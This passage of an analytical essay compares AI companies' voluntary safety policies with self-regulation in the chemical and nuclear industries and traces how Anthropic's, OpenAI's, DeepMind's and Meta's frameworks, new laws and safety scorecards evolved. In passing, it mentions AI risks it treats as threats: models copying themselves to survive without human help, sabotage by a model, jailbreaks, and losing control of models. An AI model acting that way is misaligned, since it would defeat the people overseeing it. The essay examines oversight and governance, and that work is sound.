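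The trial is strong evidence that inspectors who depend on a company for business can mislead the public, and that better terms can make them more honest. It does not show that changing who pays would be enough, because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package. Reported pollution jumped when they began paying a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

These results are relevant to AI wherever an evaluator needs a developer's money, access or goodwill. They support Karpf's doubts about embedded evaluators who may hope for a job at the company they are checking. They also suggest a remedy, which is to have someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluators, and to have a second team repeat some of their tests without warning.

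The remedy would be harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had legal limits on pollutants and an agreed way to measure each one, so engineers could show when an auditor was wrong. No comparable measurement shows how likely a model is to escape human control. Gujarat's regulator also punished offenders. In the year before the trial, it had the water or power cut off at about one plant in ten. An honest report on an AI model would have less effect if nobody had the power to act on it.

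### A safety code without penalties

The American chemical industry tried to improve without outside inspectors. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 its main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. The association did this partly to repair the industry's reputation, which seems to be a typical motive. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found them only in industries that the public and government considered untrustworthy, out of control or inherently unsafe.

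Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to preparing for emergencies, but did not specify how far a company had to cut its emissions. Members set their own targets and graded their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined the programme, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

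King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using reports of toxic emissions that the US government had required from factories since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies up to 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers. After the programme began, they improved no faster than non-members and possibly more slowly. In one of the paper's estimates, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. The evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker than the evidence that they improved no faster. When King and Lenox compared each company's relative performance with its own record, the gap was no longer statistically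 significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could have pointed to a large, real fall in its own pollution and credited the programme. King and Lenox could test that claim because many companies had not joined. They suspected that the programme made careful and careless companies look alike, which made it harder for outsiders to put pressure on the careless ones.

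Other explanations are possible. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Responsible Care may also have directed public attention towards companies that had not joined, pushing them to improve. The study measured only emissions, so it could have missed progress on workplace accidents or emergency planning.

The programme's defenders told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at the university where Lenox was then teaching, that the programme had changed. They pointed to a modernised management system and a new security programme that required outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). These changes answered part of the criticism, but they came more than a decade after the launch. Lenox credited most of the industry's progress to public pressure and greater efficiency.

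Under Responsible Care, as under the early AI safety frameworks, companies wrote the rules, set their own targets and judged their own progress at a time of public alarm. The study shows that a whole industry can adopt such a code without its members outperforming companies that did not sign. It also raises the possibility that a published policy is slight evidence against a company, if the companies with the most to hide are the most eager to adopt one.

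But the parallel doesn't show whether AI frameworks reduce risk. Almost every leading AI developer now has one, so there are few without one to compare them with, and no government keeps a record of AI risk like the one for toxic emissions. Factory emissions can be measured every year, but the worst harms from AI may come without gradual warning, so a developer could take serious risks for years before anything went wrong.

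### Why nuclear operators may have done better

American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Joseph Rees, in a 1994 book that King and Lenox cite, credits it with greatly reducing the risk of further accidents. King and Lenox point out that INPO involved fewer companies than Responsible Care, and that these companies competed less because the government regulated their business. They add that INPO, unlike Responsible Care, had a way to deal with companies that ignored it.

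INPO assessed its members' plants itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can shut reactors down, stood behind it. INPO twice passed its findings to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Operators had reason to take criticism from their own industry seriously because they knew the commission might intervene if they did not.

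The evidence that INPO succeeded is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care disappointed. Rees studied a single industry in depth and had no group of similar companies outside the institute to compare with its members. The commission was also regulating the same plants, so it may deserve much of the credit. The case suggests that self-policing can work alongside a strong regulator, but it is poor evidence that self-policing can replace one.

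King and Lenox conclude that an industry code probably needs "informed outsiders" who can examine each company and punish those that fall short. King gave similar advice in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. The article says effective programmes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

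Frontier AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and an accident at one would damage all of them. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that such shared harm gives an industry a reason to regulate itself, but also tempts each company to leave the effort to others. The temptation is stronger in AI than it was in nuclear power, because an AI developer that slows down can lose customers to a rival within months.

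Anthropic has said that it would probably slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. An AI version of INPO could verify this if its inspectors had access to the models that developers use internally and the expertise to judge them. The nuclear case suggests that it would also need to report to an authority with the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

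## What the written safety policies promise and who can enforce them

When a developer writes down the conditions under which it would pause, outsiders can later check whether it followed them. The developer can also rewrite its own safety framework, but outsiders can compare the versions. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. It made its promise to pause easier to escape in the second major version and dropped it as a general rule in the third.

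### Anthropic's first promise

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy (2023) aimed to prevent catastrophes directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were modeled on biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each ASL set the safeguards required for a given degree of dangerous ability. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half the tasks in a test of its ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

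Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to trigger while a model still needed six times more effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that fell just short of triggering one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still have only two-thirds of the effective compute needed to reach that level.

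Anthropic promised to stop training and investigate if a test indicated that a model was close to the next level before the safeguards were ready. It could resume if it found the test too sensitive and wrote a better one. If the model was in fact close, training would wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

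In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out treating a dangerous model as acceptable because other companies' models were dangerous too. It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards didn't qualify. Even in such an emergency, Anthropic would consult governments and make its case in public as far as it could.

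From the start, Anthropic's board could revoke the pause commitment by amending the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company created to keep its mission in view. But the company presented the commitment as a serious constraint. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's submission to the British government, described the policy as something the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called the pause commitment perhaps its most notable aspect.

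### A wider way out

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. In a new footnote, however, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

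Anthropic could now be released from its promise because of an ordinary competitor, and Anthropic itself would judge whether that competitor was close to a threshold and how serious the risk was.

The same revision raised the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because, the company said, the science could not support a precise figure. Signs that a model could copy itself had previously triggered stronger safeguards, but now they were a "checkpoint" that prompted more tests and preparation. Anthropic also committed to write reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, protect staff who reported violations from retaliation, and pay an outside party to check roughly once a year that it had followed its procedures.

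Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft of a model by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) was more likely than theft to lead to this. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect.

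### Version 3.0 and after

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish what it finds. It writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

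Parts of the pause commitment remain in an appendix, but they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, this kind of research-automating model and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but will not necessarily delay. None of these promises requires a delay when the evidence about competitors is unclear.

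Two new kinds of document partly replace the old commitment. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must say when it considers a model dangerous, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

An outside organisation has to review a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams and its public version is significantly redacted. A version is significantly redacted if it leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model is that capable, and its officers, its board or the trust can declare a report significantly redacted.

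Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, incorporates four more revisions made between April and July. In April the trust gained the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The company also added a statement that it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover. In July it stopped promising to show the unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees.

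The company also redefined the threshold for automated research in April and again in July. In the latest version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the overall rate of progress. For example, if effective compute normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate. Anthropic specifies that the second test is not met if AI tools speed research up dramatically but other factors slow it down by as much. The threshold determines when outside review is mandatory and when the remaining promises to delay apply.

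| Version | Promise to stop | When rivals' conduct can change it | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release if safeguards are not ready | Only in an extreme emergency | No regular review |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The same in principle, with temporary safeguards allowed | When a rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Yearly check of procedures |
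| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | Always | Yearly check of procedures, and review of some Risk Reports |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, with a statement that other pauses remain possible | Always | The same, and whenever the trust asks |

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. The company would release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. Like Anthropic's first policy, the framework set a level of risk at which the company would stop developing a model.

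In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the four ratings with two thresholds. Models with "high" capability need adequate safeguards before release, and those with "critical" capability also need them during development. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk under the framework. A new clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer builds or releases a system with high or critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

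OpenAI's clause resembles the footnote that Anthropic had added six months earlier, but is stricter in some ways. Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival was about to cross a threshold, and did not promise to keep stronger safeguards than that rival. The weakness of OpenAI's condition is that a company can meet it with very few safeguards if the least careful developer has almost none.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has relied less on promises to stop. In the February 2025 version, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others did something similar. Anthropic's change a year later moved it towards Google's existing position.

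Meta made a firmer promise in its framework, also from February 2025. It would stop developing a model that reached its "critical" threshold if it could not reduce the risk. But a model reached that threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, so the promise might no longer apply once other tools made the same attack possible. In its 2023 footnote, Anthropic had ruled out that argument when the other tools were rival companies' language models.

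### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests had not produced clear answers. By then its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited RAND, a research organisation, which had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

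Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a fuller and more personal defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that if one company paused alone, it would probably backfire, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat the pause as an opportunity and officials would see a company raising the alarm without convincing evidence. He also thinks that the leader in a race is better placed to propose ending it than a company that has dropped out. He does not rule out a lone pause in future, but doubts that anyone can specify in advance when it would be wise.

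Karnofsky's other main argument is that the hard triggers had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to meet the security requirements in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore badly damage the company. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic made an unreasonable call.

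On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new version of its policy appeared, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its first threshold for automated AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Karnofsky's account of the pressure is credible because it does not flatter his employer. But the pressure arose because the company that judged whether the threshold had been crossed would also face the consequences if it had. This conflict of interest resembles the one in Gujarat, where plants paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Giving the decision to an independent body would also have relieved the pressure, without removing the trigger.

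Critics focus on how Anthropic benefited from the promise while it lasted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their objections in April in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In it, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, the alignment researcher who later agreed publicly with Coxon, had once rebuked a critic for calling the conditions for a pause unclear, and pointed to the bolded passage that set them out. The governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says that the company and its staff used the commitment to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones.

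Anthropic's side concedes part of this. Karnofsky writes that it was easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Drake Thomas, an employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that he and many other staff presented the commitments as more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. But Thomas thinks critics have taken Hubinger's comment out of context, and that the early policy was meant to make binding rules more likely by showing that they could work. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made any kind of U-turn.

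Mowshowitz also objects to the new wording. Under version 2, Anthropic could relax its safeguards if a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to. Now, he says, Anthropic can cross first. He is right, except in the rare case where Anthropic knows that it is well ahead with a model that can automate research. Chris Painter of METR worried that without a fixed threshold that halts development, danger could build slowly and never set off an alarm. Another commenter, I. M. J. McInnis, argued that developers help to create political will and don't just have to wait for it, so Anthropic should have told the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Amodei partly did this when he later called for a slower pace, though he still opposes a general pause.

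Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep its word regardless of the consequences. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still be held accountable. Mowshowitz thanked the company for announcing the change before releasing a model that would have broken the old rules.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the research institute GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively because they thought that dropping the commitment to pause made the release of unacceptably dangerous models more likely. They changed their minds as they studied the text. In their view, if Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have had to either pause and fall behind or use the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its own models added little risk. They preferred that it drop the promise and explain why, partly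 because they had already doubted that it would ever pause. They also valued the Risk Reports' coverage of internal models and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

Williams and Freund still had some doubts, because Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and because other companies might copy the weaker promises without the reports. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had.

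Despite the two sides' tone, Karnofsky and most of the critics agreed that no frontier developer was likely to pause alone for long because of a policy like this. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a company can stop by itself at least briefly, but not that it would stop for the years Karnofsky had in mind. The policy's history is therefore good evidence that competition overrides voluntary promises, but weaker evidence that Anthropic never meant its promises. A company that cared only about appearances could have kept the popular wording and quietly declared every model below the threshold.

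Outsiders should also give less weight to the promises in version 3 because of this episode. Anthropic can change them by the same procedure, and its defenders have argued at length that revising a commitment is normal.

### Who can stop a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, then send their decision to the board and the trust. The board and trust must approve a Risk Report in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. This requirement is an improvement on Version 2, which gave the same two people the final decision.

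The trust's strongest power is indirect, because Anthropic set it up to choose a majority of the company's directors, who can replace the chief executive. The safety policy gives the trust no general veto over a release. The trust can now demand an outside review, which could produce an embarrassing report, but the two executives could still go ahead with the release.

OpenAI's framework describes its internal process in more detail. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff examines the evidence and recommends whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, can reject the recommendation or decide without waiting for one. The board can reverse that decision, and has a Safety and Security Committee to oversee this work. When OpenAI restructured its for-profit business in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California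 and Delaware that the committee would keep the power to halt a release. The agreement protects that power better than a company policy could, because OpenAI cannot simply edit it. But the committee still has to learn of a problem in time and be willing to overrule the people who run the company.

Responsibility at Google DeepMind is harder to trace. Its February 2025 framework named three internal councils, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google, any of which might approve the plan for a model nearing a threshold. It did not specify which council made the final decision, or whether Google's executives could overrule it. An outsider who learned that Google had released a model against safety advice could not tell from the framework whether anyone had broken a rule.

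At all three companies, the people responsible for commercial success can normally approve a release. The directors or trustees who might stop them mostly act afterwards.

### What the law now enforces

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made some voluntary practices legally required. It applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. The state's attorney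 general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

California's law largely lets companies decide what to promise. A developer must describe its thresholds and safeguards, but the law doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Breaking a promise can therefore be illegal, but a company can legally withdraw the promise first. The fine is tiny compared with the value of a major release, so the law probably works mainly through disclosure and the embarrassment of a court case.

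Anthropic meets its legal obligations through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a document it describes as voluntary. The legal duty to follow its framework may not cover promises that appear only in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The ban on misleading statements could still apply if Anthropic misrepresented how it was carrying out that policy.

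New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators removed that ban from the final version, along with the part that would have let a court decide whether a model was too dangerous to release.

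The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable by criteria they set in advance. This restores something like a pause commitment for those companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

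The code lets signatories choose their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, but a regulator can challenge their choices. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Neither American law gives a regulator that power. The Commission has less power over models that a company uses only internally, where some of the risks that worry Anthropic would first appear.

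### Wording that outsiders can check

The 2023 policy required Anthropic to test its models every three months, and in October 2024 Anthropic reported finishing its latest round three days late. A delay that short could be identified only because the policy set a specific interval instead of promising to test "regularly". Anthropic also disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the promised sixfold buffer, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

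The public learned of the delay partly because the promise included a number, but also because Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the result. For a promise to work without that goodwill, the company must also be required to disclose the relevant facts, or to give them to an outsider who can disclose them. The Risk Reports meet this standard in one respect, since anyone can see whether a new one has appeared within six months. The promise to delay if Anthropic has "clear evidence" of a lead does not meet it, because outsiders can see neither the evidence nor rivals' progress on unreleased models.

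The wording of a commitment also affects what counts as breaking it. A company that says it "will" publish a report breaks its commitment if it doesn't publish one. Anthropic says it will "work toward a practice" of outside review, so it can truthfully say for years that it is still working toward one. OpenAI's exception concerning rivals requires it to announce that it is lowering its requirements, so using the exception without announcing it would break the policy.

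The value of a written safety policy depends on the rules for changing it. Anthropic has to publish each new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect, and it keeps a list of changes, which is why outsiders can trace the history of its pause commitment. But a company can meet that requirement and still loosen a rule and release a model on the same day. A waiting period of, say, 90 days before any weaker rule applied would give staff, customers and regulators time to object.

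Precise commitments can be counterproductive or hard to write. Anthropic found that testing every three months took time its teams should have spent improving the tests, and it has struggled to define the point at which AI automates research. Exact wording is easiest for things that a company controls and outsiders can count. For example, Williams and Freund suggest setting a minimum level of staff or spending for the safety goals in the Roadmap and requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability.

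## What scorecards and compliance studies found

OpenAI's results in three large studies of how well AI companies handle safety are compatible because each study measured something different. OpenAI received 83% when one team of researchers checked whether companies had kept a set of promises, 33% when another team compared companies' written policies with practice in older industries, and a C when a panel of experts graded companies' conduct as a whole.

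### Promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Apple joined them in 2024. Nobody set up a way to check whether they complied. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published about itself by the end of 2024.

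The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average score was 17% in the study's summary but 23% in its detailed results, because only the detailed results include three points for the software company Palantir. In both versions, at least ten companies had published nothing that earned a point. Companies have a good reason not to describe their defences in detail, but at least one company met each indicator in this group, so the others could probably reveal more without helping thieves.

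The average score for labelling AI-generated content was high, at 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models, including Anthropic, automatically received full marks on all four indicators. Without those indicators, Anthropic's overall score would fall from 80% to 77%.

Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree on about 50%, so the indicators left a lot to judgement. The two researchers disagreed on about seven items per company, which they settled in discussion with their co-authors. OpenAI and Anthropic finished one item apart, so their order means little, but differences in judgement can hardly explain the 21-item gap between OpenAI and Apple.

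Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if a company also did something that worked against it. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They were stricter about documentation, and gave Anthropic no point for empowering its trust and safety team because they found no document showing that it had.

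The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. Every company kept the promise to report what its models can do, but companies do that anyway to sell their models. Wang and her co-authors recommend that companies making such promises in future regularly publish what they did to keep them.

### How the written frameworks compare with older industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) set a much higher standard. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic received 34%, OpenAI 33% and the Canadian company Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers call their standard aspirational and say that low scores may be natural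 in such a young field. They rated the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, from before the company dropped its general promise to pause.

One criterion asks whether a framework states the maximum risk the company will accept in each area of danger. A description in words is enough. Raters gave Meta 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. They gave xAI 50% because it set a limit for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but none for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind received 10%, the lowest score above zero, because it wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

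Meta's 75% then shrank as the raters combined it with related criteria. Meta received only 10% for stating its limit in terms of both the severity of a harm and its probability. Nearly every company received nothing for seeking outside advice on its limit or for justifying a departure from industry norms. Meta's combined score for setting a limit on risk was therefore 22%. The raters added its scores for thresholds and related matters, which brought it to 27% for risk analysis as a whole. Risk analysis is one of four equally weighted parts, along with identifying risks, reducing them and governing the process, so Meta's overall score is

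(27 + 23 + 20 + 15) / 4 ≈ 21%

A framework that combined the best-scoring practices on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a lot by copying each other. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the combined framework would score 75%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors, so AI companies have examples to follow. In risk analysis, the combined framework would score only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do some of it well.

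The 54% may be higher than leading companies could practically reach, because 16 of the 65 best scores belong to other companies, which may face less pressure to carry out what they write. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored 90% for promising yearly outside audits and came third overall with 24%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose.

All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what external evaluators report, a criterion they could satisfy with one sentence. Their median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

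### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as documents. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades.

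Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ in this category, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. The reviewers found no credible plan for control at any company. They rated the top three higher mainly because those companies had done more research on the problem and supported outside researchers.

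The letter grades make some small differences look large. Anthropic scored 2.66, just below the 2.7 needed for a B-, and OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. OpenAI had received a C+ in the previous edition, so its apparent decline may reflect a very small change.

The overall grade also depends little on how companies handle existential risk, the danger that most worries critics such as Stuart Russell, who sits on the panel. Existential safety counts for one sixth of the total, the same as information sharing. If the reviewers had given Anthropic zero for existential safety, the company would still have a C+.

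### Why the raters disagree

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F | F |

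OpenAI scored 83% in one study and 33% in the other mostly because the studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues, who gave the 83%, checked whether a company had taken the minimum steps it had promised. Stelling's team judged its policy by what would be expected in an industry with decades of practice. OpenAI and its critics could each accurately quote the score that supports their case.

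Raters also disagree about what to count. The framework study scored Meta and Google DeepMind almost equally, at 21% and 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave them 5% and 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they read only the frameworks. Meta's gives more detail on how a catastrophe might happen and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other scorecards also count safety research and system cards, which favours Google DeepMind.

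The institute's grades support this explanation. Its reviewers gave the two companies similar grades for their frameworks (C for Google DeepMind, C- for Meta) but very different ones for sharing information (B- and D+). Meta's framework grade is therefore the better guide to what it has promised, and its information-sharing grade is the better guide to how it behaves.

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three studies, even though the methods differ. This agreement is better evidence than any single score that the two companies do more than their rivals. However, the studies are not fully independent, because they rely on many of the same documents and the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the index's section on frameworks.

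### What published documents leave out

Scorecards mostly measure what companies disclose and how firmly they word it. In the framework study, Amazon scored highest for protecting its models from theft, with 74%, after writing nearly three pages on the subject, including details such as the encryption standards it uses. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored zero. xAI's security may be as poor as its score suggests, or the company may have written less about it.

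Stelling and her co-authors acknowledge that they may underrate companies with good private practices and overrate those that write detailed promises but don't keep them. They also cannot tell whether a practice works. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold but set it too high to identify a dangerous model in time.

The institute tries to go further by considering news reports, lawsuits and tests of the models, and by surveying the nine companies, five of which replied. OpenAI revealed that its own staff had used a model broadly before outside testing was finished, a fact not found in its framework. But the institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true. None of these scorecards includes checks like those of the engineers who rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat.

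In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, reviewers described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual safety practices, citing the lack of independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. Most frameworks lack these things on paper too, so the examples are better evidence that the frameworks are weak than that companies ignore them.

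The Future of Life Institute wants the index to put pressure on companies through their reputations, and it may be succeeding. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. The risk is that companies will improve whatever the raters count, and a company can rewrite a policy more easily than it can change how it works.

A high score is therefore weak evidence that a company is careful. A very low score is more informative, since most leading rivals have published at least a basic policy. Six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework but had not done so when Stelling's team made its assessment.

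### Objections to the index

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. On the institute's page for the index, one reviewer, Russell, says companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Another, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible plans "scandalous".

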